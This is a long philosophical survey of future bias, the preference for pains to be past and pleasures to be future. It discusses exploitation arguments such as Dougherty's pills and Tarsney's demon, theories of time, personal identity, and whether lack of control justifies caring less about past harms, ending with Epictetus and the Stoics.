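The weak point in Dougherty's argument is the step from an irrational combination of attitudes to the irrationality of one of them. It can be rational to prefer an apple to an orange, an orange to a banana, or a banana to an apple, but it is irrational to have all three preferences at once. Dougherty considered whether future bias and risk aversion might likewise be rational separately but irrational together. He worried that this answer would be ad hoc, because circular preferences immediately seem wrong, whereas nobody has a similar sense that these two attitudes clash. He "somewhat hesitantly" blamed future bias.

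*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* replies that the problem with circular preferences is not obvious to everyone either. Philosophers and economists understand it because they have seen the money pump, and Dougherty's pills are no harder to follow. If a money pump can explain why three individually harmless preferences are irrational together, the pills can explain why two are. This seems right, but someone who is future-biased and does not mind risk will refuse both nasty pills, so the case gives her no reason to change.

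The fault might also lie in the risk aversion. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan point out that people have a good reason to insure their money, because each pound matters more to someone who has fewer of them. But if two hours of pain are exactly twice as bad as one, there is no similar reason to insure against pain. Someone who accepted the squared formula from the previous section would think there is one, because by that formula the first pill lowers the average badness of what she faces from 2.5 to about 2.36. Podgorski adds that a person may dislike gambling with pain without thinking that long pains are disproportionately bad. So it is unclear whether risk aversion about pain is rational, and Dougherty's conclusion depends on it being rational.

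The later paper also tested the pills on 100 philosophy students and excluded 25 who had misunderstood the case. Of the remaining 75, about half took each pill and a quarter took both. The researchers concluded that around a quarter of the population they tested could be pumped. But random answers would have produced much the same figures. Only 45 per cent took the second pill, lower than the share who show future bias in most simpler studies.

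### A pump that needs only future bias

Podgorski adapts Tarsney's case of Tim and the demon to remove risk aversion from the argument. In Tarsney's case, Tim has already had 10,000 shocks if he presses a button to receive one more, and 10,005 if he refuses. Podgorski adds an offer on the first day of the torture. The demon will make the next three shocks painless if Tim accepts two extra painful ones after deciding about the button. All five shocks are in the future, so Tim accepts two to avoid three. Several days later, he refuses to press the button because he cares much less about past shocks than future ones.

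| Tim's choices | Painful shocks before he decides about the button | Painful shocks afterwards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the offer, refuses the button | 10,002 | 2 | 10,004 |
| Rejects the offer, presses the button | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Accepts the offer, presses the button | 9,997 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Rejects the offer, refuses the button | 10,005 | 0 | 10,005 |

Tim ends up with 10,004 shocks. If he had rejected the offer and pressed the button, he would have had two fewer shocks before his decision and one fewer afterwards. He would have preferred this on the first day and would still prefer it at the end. Knowing about the button in advance would not have helped, because if he expected to refuse to press it, accepting the offer would still have reduced his total from 10,005 to 10,004. A temporally neutral Tim would have accepted the offer and pressed the button, for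 a total of 10,000.

The argument is now shorter:

1. A future-biased person is exploitable.
2. It is irrational to be exploitable.
3. So future bias is irrational.

Risk aversion cannot explain the exploitation in this case, but the case depends on a time machine. The story is fanciful, as are standard money-pump cases in which a trader keeps offering someone swaps. If time travel is impossible, though, a causal decision theorist can reasonably say that nobody could be exploited in this way. Tarsney's version with a predictor needs no time machine, but it works only if evidential decision theory is right. Anyone who accepts the case still has to decide whether being exploitable is irrational, and Tarsney doubts that it is.

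### Jack's dinner

Greene and Sullivan also describe a case, quoted in Kauppinen's *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, in which a single choice seems to go wrong. On Monday morning, Jack wins a free dinner at a French restaurant for any night in the coming week. The dinner will be equally good and convenient every night. He books it for Monday and enjoys it very much, but on Tuesday he wishes it were still to come and regrets not booking a later night. Regret here means only that he would prefer to have chosen differently.

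Greene and Sullivan combine this with a principle about avoiding regret:

1. A future-biased Jack knows that he will regret booking any night except the last, and that he will never regret booking the last.
2. If people know exactly what their options will lead to, it is rational for them to avoid an option they know they will regret in favour of one they know they will never regret.
3. So if future bias is rational, it is rational for Jack to wait until the last night, even if the dinner will be worse then.
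4. Waiting for a worse dinner is not rational.
5. So future bias is not rational.

Podgorski replies that if the last dinner is worse, Jack will immediately regret booking it, because on Monday morning all the dinners are still ahead of him and he has chosen a worse one. The principle therefore does not allow him to wait for it. It does allow him to wait for an equally good dinner, but that is not obviously irrational. He loses nothing by waiting, and Parfit did much the same with his marzipan.

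Kauppinen suggests that if the offer never expired, Jack could rationally wait for ever and never get his dinner, which would be absurd. But if there is always a later night, Jack cannot choose any night knowing that he will never regret the choice, so the principle as Podgorski quotes it does not apply.

The principle is also doubtful in its own right. Richard Pettigrew imagines a restaurant with two set menus, each of which starts with a pill. The first menu's pill makes you love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more, and dessert is the sorbet. The second menu's pill makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and dessert is the ice cream. You would regret choosing the first menu because you would rather have had the ice cream, and you would not regret choosing the second. But it seems foolish to choose a dessert you will hate over one you will love.

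Podgorski suggests repairing the principle by counting only regrets that the person is already committed to endorsing. This excludes the regret caused by the pill but includes Jack's, because he is already future-biased when he books. Even so, the principle would only lead Jack to choose the latest of several equally good dinners.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* considers whether this argument and Dougherty's support each other. Future bias seems to cause problems when combined with either risk aversion or regret avoidance. The simplest explanation might be that future bias is at fault in both cases, but only if risk aversion and regret avoidance are themselves rational, and there are reasons to doubt that each is.

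### The lawn, the restaurant and the soup kitchen

Dougherty's 2015 paper compares pleasures and pains with things that keep their value after an experience is over. Victoria has a free hour on Saturday and can either sunbathe or mow the lawn. A tidy lawn is worth 15 units to her, an hour of sunbathing is worth 10, and an hour of mowing is worth −10. Beforehand, mowing comes to 15 − 10 = 5 and sunbathing to 10, so she sunbathes. Afterwards, she counts the pleasure and pain of that hour at a fifth of their earlier value. Mowing now comes to 15 − 2 = 13 and sunbathing to 2, so she wishes she had mown the lawn, even though the sunbathing was as pleasant as she expected and she values a tidy lawn no more than before.

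That evening she might go to a restaurant that asks diners to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. She expects fifty minutes of pleasure, values each minute at $1, and gets out a $50 note. After the meal, fifty minutes of past pleasure are worth only as much to her as ten minutes of future pleasure, so she puts the $50 note away and leaves $10.

Kauppinen adapts another of Dougherty's cases. Tom thinks he ought to sacrifice five units of comfort for other people this week. Each hour at a soup kitchen costs him one unit, so he signs up for five hours. When his shift ends, the five hours are past and count as only one unit. He decides he still owes four and stays four more hours, but those soon count as only four-fifths of a unit. What he owes shrinks by a fifth each time, and his shifts add up to 5 + 4 + 3.2 + … = 25 hours. If he gave past discomfort no weight at all, he would owe another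 five hours after every shift.

Dougherty thinks it is irrational to change one's mind in this way, and argues as follows:

1. If you are indifferent between an experience and some amount of another good when the experience is in the future, you are rationally required to be indifferent between them when it is in the past.
2. If you are indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, you are rationally required to be indifferent between A and C.
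3. So you are rationally required to be indifferent between having an experience in the future and having it in the past.

Suppose that a minute of future pleasure is worth exactly $1 to Victoria. If that price must stay the same once the minute is over, a past minute is also worth $1 to her. She must then be indifferent between the two, so she cannot be future-biased. This rules out a compromise in which she is neutral when she trades pleasure for money but biased when she compares pleasures with each other.

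Dougherty defends a fixed price by pointing out that a dollar Victoria spends now is one she cannot spend later. She therefore needs a spending policy that she can accept at every point in her life. He also thinks people already behave like this. They do not usually regret an expensive meal or a lie-in just because it is over.

Someone who thinks past pleasure matters less will naturally think it is worth less money too, and may object that Dougherty assumes what he needs to prove. Dougherty accepts that a person could reasonably trust her intuition about the hospital case more than his premises. But he thinks his examples should make her less confident in that intuition, and that several arguments together might change her mind.

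However, some of the odd behaviour in these examples comes from the rules people follow, not from future bias. Tom gets stuck because he measures his sacrifice by how much he minds it now. If he had measured it by how unpleasant each hour was at the time, he would have gone home after five hours and still been glad the work was over. Similarly, Victoria could pay what the meal was worth to her when she ordered it. The lawn is a better example because it involves no strange rule, but it ends only in a wish. Many people would see nothing irrational in looking at long grass in the evening and wishing they had mown it. Kauppinen's own answer is that people need to keep their valuations fixed only when they act on them, so Parfit's patient can rationally hope his operation is over.

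### Is it irrational to be exploitable?

Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden hold that exploitation shows a person to be irrational only if the person controls all the choices involved at some one time. Dolores never does, because on Sunday she cannot decide what she will do on Tuesday, and by Tuesday it is too late to change her first choice. If she could decide about both pills at once, she would not take both.

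Hedden defends a more general view, *time-slice rationality*, which holds that every requirement of rationality concerns a person at a single moment. He argues that what it is rational for you to do depends on your own perspective, and that your beliefs and desires at other times are no more part of your present perspective than someone else's are. His other argument, about personal identity, uses a case in which a machine scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy is you, but Hedden thinks we can tell whether you and the copy are each being rational without settling that question. If rationality required your preferences to agree over time, we would have to settle it first.

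According to Podgorski, Pettigrew replies that if a person is exploited, some other series of choices would have been better by her own preferences at every time. This doesn't show that some other set of preferences would always have served her better. For example, Tim would avoid the demon's trap if he gave up his future bias. But without that bias, if the demon had offered him only the button, he would have pressed it and had one more shock ahead of him, which is worse by his present preferences.

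Ordinary changes in preference can also make people exploitable. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will pay to swap an orange for an apple on Monday, then pay again to swap back on Tuesday. Someone who cares mostly about her career at 25 and about her family at 40 could lose money in the same way, but few people would call her irrational.

A principle requiring people to prefer now whatever they expect to prefer later would rule out such changes. Hedden rejects this principle. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* illustrates it with Annie, who can walk to a swamp or to a headland and knows that she will be glad of whichever walk she takes. The principle implies that she ought to prefer whichever walk she expects to take, but expecting to do something is not a reason to do it.

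Dougherty replies that future bias differs from an ordinary change of mind. Someone who becomes more conservative in middle age no longer accepts her earlier political views, and when she was young she did not accept her later ones. But on Sunday, when Dolores prefers the short operation, she thinks that on Tuesday it will be appropriate to prefer the operation that is then past. On Tuesday, she prefers the past operation and still thinks her Sunday preference was appropriate.

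Podgorski uses this idea to construct an argument that even Hedden could consider, because it concerns only what a person accepts at one time:

1. A future-biased person is rationally committed to endorsing, now, the preferences that the same bias will give her later.
2. Those preferences, together with her present ones, make her exploitable.
3. It is irrational to endorse preferences that make one exploitable.
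4. So it is irrational to be future-biased now.

Podgorski thinks this is promising but does not know what "endorsing" could mean. It cannot mean wanting to have the later preferences, because on the first day of the torture, when all the shocks are still to come, Tim would want his later self to press the button. Nor can it mean believing that the later preferences are rational. Pettigrew has argued carefully that exploitable preferences can be rational, and someone who believes him on good evidence is not irrational, even if Pettigrew is wrong.

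The disagreement then depends on how much a person at different times is like a single agent. Suppose a husband pays £1 to turn the heating up and his wife pays £1 to turn it down again. They have wasted £2, but neither of them is irrational. Dolores has been unlucky if her Sunday and Tuesday selves are like this couple, but has worked against herself if they are one agent. Brink and Dougherty think they are one agent, because agents exist over time and can hardly do anything in an instant; even brushing your teeth takes a few minutes. But coordinating with yourself for that long does not require you to care equally about past and future pain, so neutralists still need to explain why being one agent over time does.

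## Does being past matter in itself?

Neutralists think that whether a pain is past or future is as arbitrary as whether it falls on a Monday. A defender of future bias could answer them by explaining why the difference matters. Hare (2013), in *Time*, reports that many people, when asked for an explanation, say that past pains are gone for ever or that future pains are still to come. He points out that this only repeats that the pains are past or future. He wants a reason that could persuade a rational alien who did not already share the bias. Leaving control aside, a defender can look for such a reason in the nature of time or in how people are related to their earlier and later selves.

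### The passage of time

On a *dynamic* view of time, also called the A-theory, being past, present or future is a real feature of an event, and this feature changes as time passes. On a *static* view, the B-theory, events are only earlier or later than one another. Calling an event past just locates it relative to the speaker, as calling a tree "on the left" does.

The static view makes future bias look odd. Hare imagines standing in a row of soldiers, knowing that one of them has toothache, and wanting to be to the south of the pain. If time is like a row of soldiers, wanting to be later than a pain seems just as arbitrary. (Arthur Prior's argument from relief starts from the attitude instead, and uses it against the static view.)

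A static theorist can reply that time is not much like a row of soldiers, since people know more about the past than the future, for example, and causes come before their effects. But Hare cannot see why anyone should want a pain to be of the kind they can know more about. Some philosophers also think the future is open, meaning there is not yet any fact about what will happen. But that seems to be a reason to want bad events to be in the future, where they might still not happen.

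Dynamic theories of time disagree about which times exist, and a defender might hope that real pains matter more than unreal ones. According to *presentism*, only the present exists. This might justify preferring a pain yesterday to a pain now, but not to a pain tomorrow, because yesterday's pain and tomorrow's are equally unreal.

According to the *moving spotlight* theory, all times exist and the present is special, as if a light were moving along the series of events. Yesterday's pain and tomorrow's are both real, and neither is present. Someone who defends caring more about tomorrow's pain may say that pains matter because of what they are like when present, and that the light is moving towards tomorrow's pain, which will therefore be present. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, replies that a pain that will be present is just a future pain, so this gives no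 independent reason to care about it more.

The *growing block* theory holds that only the past and present exist, and that reality grows as time passes. If pains that exist matter more than pains that don't, people should care more about yesterday's pain than tomorrow's, which is the reverse of future bias.

That leaves the *shrinking block* theory, on which the present and future exist and events stop existing once they are over. It fits the bias best, but Podgorski notes that almost nobody accepts it, and Hare knows of no reason to accept it that would persuade someone without the bias. Even if the theory is true, it may not justify the bias, because past pains did exist and it is not obvious why existing should matter more than having existed. Growing-block theorists often say that the past is real but "dead", meaning that only people in the present are conscious. If the future is dead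 in the same way, nobody is feeling tomorrow's pain, so its existence alone seems to give no reason for concern.

Hare also objects that the shrinking block would justify future bias about every kind of bad event, yet he does not care whether a football team he dislikes has just won or is about to win. The experiments that found future bias about things other than pleasure and pain weaken this objection.

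Podgorski suggests that these theories give better support to *present bias*, the preference for pleasures to happen now and pains to happen at some other time. Presentism holds that only present experiences are real, and versions of the other three theories hold that only present experiences are felt. Philosophers have rarely discussed this preference separately, though *There's No Time Like the Present* investigates whether it is related to people's beliefs about which times exist.

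A defender can still say that future pains matter more simply because they will happen, and that no further explanation is possible. Hare thinks this kind of answer is sometimes acceptable. He could not persuade an alien that an intense pain is worse than a mild one, and this does not trouble him. But he thinks that anyone who cares about how a pain is related to *them* owes an explanation. On the static view, being past is only a relation of this kind, so the defender can leave the preference unexplained only if time passes. Hare's demand may be too strong, because a pain's being my child's is also a relation to me, and most people would care more about their own child's pain without being able to say why.

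At most, then, the passage of time allows for future bias but does not explain it. It is also not clear that people have the bias because they believe that time passes, a hypothesis that *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* tested.

### An operation in the Middle Ages

Podgorski imagines a patient who can have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow or travel by time machine to the Middle Ages and have it there. Medieval medicine is worse, so the operation would take two hours. If she wants her pain to be in the world's past, she has a reason to go, because the pain would have ended centuries ago. But going seems foolish, since she would still have two hours of pain ahead of her.

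Karhu adopts David Lewis's distinction between *external time*, the order of events in the world, and *personal time*, the order in which someone lives through them. The two orders match in every known case and differ only in stories about time travel.

| | Ahead in the person's own life | Behind in the person's own life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later in the world | You will have ten hours of agony tomorrow. | You had ten hours of agony in your youth and have since travelled back to the fourteenth century. |
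| Earlier in the world | Tomorrow you will travel back to 1350 and have ten hours of agony there. | You had ten hours of agony in your youth. |

Karhu expects people to dread the agony in 1350 as much as agony tomorrow. He also expects a traveller in the fourteenth century to care little about the agony of his youth, although it is six centuries in the future. He admits slight discomfort about the second case, because in a way the pain will come again.

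Podgorski's patient might refuse the trip for other reasons. A temporal neutralist would refuse because two hours are worse than one, and someone who discounts only settled harms would refuse because she can still avoid the medieval operation. Karhu's cases rule out both explanations, because nobody in them can avoid the pain and the amount is always the same. The difference between dread and indifference therefore seems to come from where the pain falls in the person's own life.

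If that is right, a theory about the world's past and future would justify a preference that people do not have. The static view would also be less of a threat to the preference they do have. But the cases show only what people care about. Someone who believes in the shrinking block could insist that the agony in 1350 does matter less, and that people are wrong to dread it. Time travel may also be impossible, although Podgorski thinks the reactions of people who believe in it are still evidence of what they take to matter.

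Karhu gives another example for readers who distrust time travel. In it, you will be frozen, unconscious, for either a day or a hundred years, and will have ten hours of agony when you wake. He predicts that almost everyone would be indifferent between the two. This suggests that nearness in external time does not matter to people, but it is only indirect evidence about the difference between past and future.

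Kristie Miller, whose work Karhu discusses, agrees about the medieval case but suspects that people would care just as much about their past pain if they thought they could affect it. In her example, which resembles Tim's choice about the button, accepting one unit of pain tomorrow means that you will have had five units yesterday instead of seven. Miller tentatively predicts that you would accept. Karhu, by contrast, would readily accept seven hours of pain yesterday to avoid one hour ahead. If Miller is right, people who seem to favour their own future are really favouring the part of their lives that they can affect.

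### Depending on an earlier self

Karhu thinks a defender of caring more about the future should ask whether people have less reason to care about their past selves, rather than whether being past makes a pain less bad. He starts from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea that how much self-interested reason you have to care about an event depends partly on how good or bad it is for the person it happens to, and partly on how strongly you are now connected to that person. Many people think they have less self-interested reason to care about what happens to them after severe dementia, though they would still be the same person. This suggests that the relevant connection is something other than identity. Identity also connects you equally to your past and future selves, so it could not justify caring more about the future.

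Karhu proposes that the connection runs one way. Suppose you learn that you will be vaporised in your sleep tonight and that, by chance, an exact duplicate will appear in your bed. Most people would find this almost as bad as death, because the duplicate's life would not depend on yours at all. Now suppose you learn that *you* are the duplicate and that the original was vaporised last night. Karhu thinks this would be unsettling but not nearly as bad. He therefore suggests that you have self-interested reason to care about people whose existence and mental life depend on yours in the right way, as those of your future selves do, but not about people on whom yours depend, such as your past selves.

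Taken strictly, this view gives people no self-interested reason to care about past pain, though they could still feel sympathy for their past selves, as they do for friends. Karhu also offers a weaker version, in which people are still connected to their past selves, but less strongly.

Karhu gives an argument that does not rely on future bias, since someone might suspect that the two reactions to the duplicate are just more examples of it. The argument uses a well-known case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Karhu calls the original man Wholly and the two survivors Lefty and Righty.

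1. Wholly has full self-interested reason to care about Lefty, and also about Righty.
2. If one person has full self-interested reason to care about another, he should give about as much weight to the other's self-interested concerns as the other should.
3. Suppose the connection holds equally in both directions. Then Lefty has full self-interested reason to care about Wholly.
4. So Lefty should share Wholly's concern for Righty, and care about Righty's coming pain almost as much as his own.
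5. Lefty has no such reason, so the connection does not hold equally in both directions.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because Lefty might care fully about everything Wholly went through without adopting Wholly's concern for a third person's future. Karhu accepts that the two kinds of concern can differ in principle, but finds it hard to see how they could differ very much in a rational person.

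An advantage of the proposal is that it need not apply to other people. In another of Karhu's examples, Amy had five hours of pain yesterday and Betty will have four hours later today. Both will have five more hours tomorrow, and there is enough of a drug to spare one of them an hour. Karhu expects almost everyone to give it to Amy, who will have ten hours in total to Betty's nine. But if only future pain counted, Betty would be worse off, with nine hours ahead of her to Amy's five. A defence based on the nature of time has trouble explaining the choice of Amy, because yesterday is equally past for everyone. On Karhu's account, by contrast, you are no more connected to Betty's future than to Amy's past.

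Podgorski accepts that future selves depend on present ones in a way that past selves do not, but objects that present selves depend on past ones in the same way. My mental states cause those of my future self, just as my past self's caused mine. It is unclear why causing someone's mental states should give me a reason to care more about them if their causing mine does not. I cause some of my students' beliefs, as my teachers caused some of mine, yet this does not seem to be a reason to favour my students over my teachers. The link between earlier and later selves is much closer, as Podgorski concedes, but that does not explain why it should give me a reason to care more about my later selves and not my earlier ones. Other connections might even be reasons to care more about my past selves, since I know them better than my future ones and may have reason to be grateful to them.

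### The bias among other attitudes

Samuel Scheffler defends future bias without looking for a special fact that justifies it. Sidgwick thought that equal concern for every part of one's life was central to the ordinary idea of rationality. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong, since most people have strong preferences that conflict with such equal concern.

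Scheffler returned to the subject in his book *One Life to Lead* (2025). Thomas Nagel, reviewing it in the London Review of Books, explains that Scheffler treats future bias as one of many attitudes that change as a life goes on. People feel guilt and pride about what they have done, and hope and fear about what may happen. Grief usually fades, even though the person is still dead, because the mourner's reasons for getting on with life gradually regain their importance. Gratitude need not fade. A coming pain belongs to what Scheffler calls a person's "deliberative landscape", because she has to prevent it or prepare for it. Once it is over, she can recognise how bad it was by being relieved.

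Most of these examples are emotions, but future bias is a preference. A neutralist can agree that fear is for future pains and relief is for past ones, and still deny that ten hours of pain yesterday are better than one hour today. The Marginal Revolution post *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (2025) picks out an example closer to a preference, where someone who will write six good books in her life cares how many are still to come. But she may just want work to look forward to, which would not show that she should care less about past pain.

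Scheffler argues that rationality does not generally require neutrality, and that people who thoroughly adopted it would find it harder to form and keep the relationships they value most. He does not claim to show that rationality requires the bias. Esoteric Revue's *One Life to Lead* (2025) quotes him as saying that he is reluctant to criticise the bias because it is "woven into the fabric of human life". This may be a good reason not to try to get rid of the bias, but it does not settle whether past pain merits less concern. In *All in good time*, a commentary on the book, Martin (2026) suggests that there are more fundamental reasons to reject neutrality than those based on relationships.

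### Can anyone assess the preference?

Hare surveys the arguments on both sides and concludes that any facts about whether people ought to be future-biased are "brutish", and that philosophy is badly suited to uncover them. Phillips goes further and argues that there are no such facts, because future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational.

In her main example, a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. Most people would prefer the future holiday. Phillips argues that nobody can represent the two options in the way that a rational assessment of this preference would require:

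1. A preference between two options can be rational or irrational only if the person could, in principle, represent both options adequately and judge their value to her on that basis.
2. If the preference is future-biased, representing the past holiday adequately means representing it as past, because its being past is part of her reason for rejecting it.
3. It also means representing the holiday as present, because to judge how enjoyable it would be she has to imagine it from the inside, as if she were having it.
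4. Nobody can represent the same experience as both past and present in one coherent representation.
5. So future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational.

Phillips considers three ways around this. You could compare whole lives, one containing the great holiday and the other the lesser one, but then neither holiday is past or future. You could judge from your actual place in time, but your actual past does not contain the great holiday. Or you could imagine being in a different life at a point after the great holiday. But if you imagine only remembering the holiday, you are judging a memory, and if you imagine being on it, it is present again.

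Phillips's conclusion would also answer neutralists who say that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too. She thinks near bias can still be irrational if we define it by what people do, such as choosing a smaller pleasure because it comes sooner. She holds that future bias cannot be defined this way because nobody can choose between a past option and a future one.

The third premise is the weakest. A person may need to imagine an experience from the inside to judge how good or bad it is, but she does not have to think of it as past in the same act of imagination. She can imagine the holiday as if it were happening, judge how enjoyable it would be, and then consider what it would mean for it to be over. Phillips replies that these represent two different situations, since the person is at a different time in each. But a judgement can draw on more than one representation,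 as it does when someone compares two flats by imagining living in each. Phillips allows that the best response to her argument may be to reject her conditions on representing the options. Parfit's patient can imagine what ten hours of surgery feel like and also believe that they would be over, and he needs both thoughts to know what he is hoping for.

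## Does lack of control justify caring less?

Someone who shrugs off yesterday's pain will usually give a simpler reason than any theory about time or the self: there is nothing she can do about it now. People say there is no use crying over spilt milk, and the same reason seems to cover milk that is certain to spill tomorrow. In steps, the argument is:

1. Concern about harms exists to guide action, by getting people to prevent harms or make them less bad.
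2. A person can do nothing about a harm that is settled for her.
3. An attitude is out of place where it cannot do what it exists to do.
4. So a settled harm merits less concern than an equal harm that she can still prevent.
5. Past harms are settled, at least outside stories about time machines, so they merit less concern too.

If the argument works, it answers the complaint that future bias is as arbitrary as Garfield's dislike of pain on Mondays, because whether someone can still prevent a pain, unlike the day of the week, matters to what she should do.

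Philosophers often credit Hume with this argument, but *Future bias in action* says this reading is probably mistaken. Hume used lack of control to explain only why the past does not affect choices. He does not seem to consider it as an explanation for the past's weaker effect on the passions. He was right to keep the two apart. It follows from what choosing is that nobody can choose the past, but nothing similar follows about dread or distress. Steps 1 and 3 of the argument therefore have to supply the connection between choice and emotion.

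### An operation nobody can stop

Suppose that Ruth and Ivan will each have an hour of painful surgery tomorrow. Ruth could still cancel hers, although she won't, because she needs it. Ivan can't cancel his, because he is a conscript and the army has ordered it. If lack of control justifies caring less, Ruth's hour merits more concern than Ivan's. Ruth does have to think about whether to go through with hers, but once she has decided, it is hard to see why she has more to dread than he does.

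Parfit (1984) used his prisoner to make this point. The prisoner dreads the torture beforehand and is greatly relieved afterwards, although he could do nothing about it at either time. Karhu, who cites several other philosophers for the same observation, doubts that people would care much less about a future pain "when and because" they knew it to be inevitable. A prisoner who has known for weeks may well be calmer, but that could be because he has had time to get used to the idea rather than because the torture is inevitable.

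The prisoner's feelings do not prove that his torture merits them, so a defender of the argument can insist that he is mistaken and should be as calm at noon as he will be at midnight. This position is consistent, but it no longer justifies the way people ordinarily feel, because it implies that both dread of unavoidable pain and distress about past pain are mistaken.

Another odd result of step 4 is that bad news can give someone a reason to care less about what is coming. When the guard bolts the cell door, he removes the prisoner's last chance of escape and so gives him a reason to care less about the torture. The woman with the bad tooth could give herself a similar reason by missing her dentist appointment.

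Podgorski raises a similar doubt about pleasures. If you will enjoy a favourite song tonight just as much whether you put it on yourself or a café happens to play it, being in control doesn't seem to be a reason to prefer putting it on yourself. A defender may reply that the argument is only about how much thought and feeling to give each pleasure, not which is better. That is probably the best way to read it, but then it doesn't justify the preference of Parfit's hospital patient. He would rather have had ten hours of pain yesterday than have one hour today, and advice about where to direct his attention doesn't make the ten hours any less bad.

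The remaining case is pain that is past but preventable. If past pain merits little concern only because nobody can affect it, the concern should return when somebody can. Dale Dorsey thinks it would barely return, and Kristie Miller thinks it would return in full. The survey in *Future bias in action* found that the bias toward the future was weaker in this case but did not disappear.

In *Prudence and past selves* (2017), Dorsey argues that caring more about the present and future than about the past is defensible for some goods but not for long-term projects. A defender of the control argument could explain this exception by pointing out that a scientist can still affect whether her ten years of work on a vaccine will succeed, while nobody can now make last year's headaches hurt less. That would explain why she should still care about the project, but it would not show that she should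 care less about the headaches.

### Useful attitudes and fitting ones

Worrying about a pain that nobody can prevent makes you lose sleep and achieves nothing. That is a good reason to stop worrying if you can, but it is what philosophers call the *wrong kind of reason* for thinking that the pain does not merit worry. A reason is of the wrong kind if it counts for or against having an attitude without bearing on whether the object merits that attitude. The demon's threat was a reason of this kind for valuing the saucer of mud.

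Parfit makes the same criticism without using the term. He argues that if an attitude is bad for us, this shows at most that we should try to change it. He quotes Hume's answer to anyone who tells a mourner that his sorrow is fruitless: "Very true, and for that very reason I am sorry." The mourner is sorry partly because nothing can bring the dead person back, so pointing this out does not give him less to be sorry about.

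A defender could reply that what an attitude fits depends on its purpose. The purpose of belief is to represent how things are, so a false belief is defective even if it is comforting. If the purpose of concern is to guide action, perhaps concern does not fit harms that no action can affect. Some attitudes, such as intention, do seem to work like this. Parfit points out that nobody can intend to have done something yesterday. A prisoner also can't intend to escape once he is certain that escape is impossible.

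Wanting is different, because people can want things they cannot affect. Reading van Gogh's letters, Parfit may want it to be true that van Gogh knew how great his achievement was. He can do nothing about it, but the wish isn't confused. Parfit accepts that beings who could never act would have no desires, but it doesn't follow that people must be able to act on every desire they have. Similarly, curiosity presumably exists to get people to find things out, but the last words of someone who died alone are no less interesting because nobody will ever learn them.

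So step 1 could be true of concern in general while step 3 is false of particular cases. Whether this happens with dread depends on whether dread is more like intending or wanting, and it seems more like wanting. Suppose a ship is going to sink within the hour unless the captain takes a slim chance to beach it, while a passenger locked in a cabin can only wait. The captain has more to think about, but the sinking is just as fearsome for the passenger.

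### A policy for what cannot be changed

A more modest defence justifies the general habit, not every instance of it. Parfit discusses it on behalf of an opponent who thinks that people should care equally about every part of their future, but who wants to excuse them for caring less about the past. This opponent says that attitudes cannot be "fine-tuned", so a good habit can have side effects such as the prisoner's dread. Future bias directs people's attention to roughly the right place, because they can affect much of the future and none of the past. If they minded past pains as much as coming ones, they would be distracted from the pains they could still avoid.

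Parfit replies that this argument would also justify near bias, which his opponent thinks irrational. People have less time to prevent a pain due this afternoon than one due next year, so it is useful to worry more about near pains. People also worry more about near pains that they cannot prevent, but the opponent has already excused exceptions of that kind.

The opponent might then say that only near bias does damage. Proximus can exchange an hour of pain today for ten hours next year, but nobody can exchange it for ten hours yesterday. Parfit answers that doing damage does not make an attitude irrational. He adds that the objection is circular, because it measures damage over a person's whole life, and a near-biased person cares more about the part that is coming soon. He also denies that future bias is harmless, since people without it would not be sad that good things were behind them.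 Dougherty's pill example, published much later, shows another way future bias can leave someone worse off.

*Future bias in action* considers a different policy, which is to care less about whatever one cannot affect. This seems easier to justify than weighing events by their dates regardless of whether anyone can affect them. The policy depends directly on what matters to action, which is whether one can make a difference, and anyone following it can adjust when the facts change. For example, a man who has stopped thinking about an illness he believed incurable should start again when he reads that there is a treatment.

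But a rule about control implies that the prisoner should care less about his torture as soon as he is sure he can't escape. The cruder rule about dates doesn't imply this, because his torture is in the future. The defender has to choose between the rule about dates, which fits what most people feel but relies on a rough correlation between time and control, and a rule based on control itself, which implies that the prisoner's dread is excessive.

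Either rule may be a sensible way to manage limited attention. Going over yesterday's surgery takes time away from preparing for tomorrow's. A prisoner who is certain that every door is locked should stop trying the handles, and he might do well to stop imagining escapes. But these practical reasons don't affect how bad the torture is or how much dread it merits. The objection about the wrong kind of reason applies to a useful policy as it did to a single useful attitude.

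### Epictetus on the sinking ship

The Stoics held that a future we cannot prevent should not trouble us, a conclusion most people resist. Epictetus taught philosophy in the Roman Empire in the first and second centuries, and his student Arrian compiled the *Handbook* from his teaching. It begins by distinguishing what is up to us, such as our judgements, desires and aversions, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputations. Epictetus advises people to be averse only to things in the first group, and warns that anyone who is averse to illness, death or poverty will be miserable.

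In the *Discourses*, Epictetus gives the example of a traveller on a sea voyage, who can choose the captain, the crew and the day of departure. If a storm comes, he has done his part, and handling the ship is someone else's business. If the ship sinks, he does the only thing he still can, which is to drown without fear and without complaining to God. Elsewhere Epictetus says that a man who has to die a little later should have his dinner first, since it is dinner time.

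Epictetus would therefore tell the prisoner to be calm before the torture as well as after it. He would also advise calm about harms that can still be prevented. Even while the traveller is choosing his captain, the weather is not up to him, so he should take sensible precautions without being troubled by what might happen. The same goes for the toothache that a visit to the dentist would prevent. A perfect Stoic would act differently towards preventable and settled harms but feel the same calm about both. He would also feel the same about past and future pain, as temporal neutralists recommend, because he would have reduced his concern about the future to the level most people have about the past.

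The Stoics could recommend this because they held that only vice is bad, and so pain is not. They thought it reasonable to prefer health to illness, but they also thought a life can go perfectly well without health. If ten hours of agony are not bad, they merit no distress, whether or not anyone can prevent them. Someone who thinks that agony is bad cannot reach the Stoic conclusion just by reflecting on what she controls.

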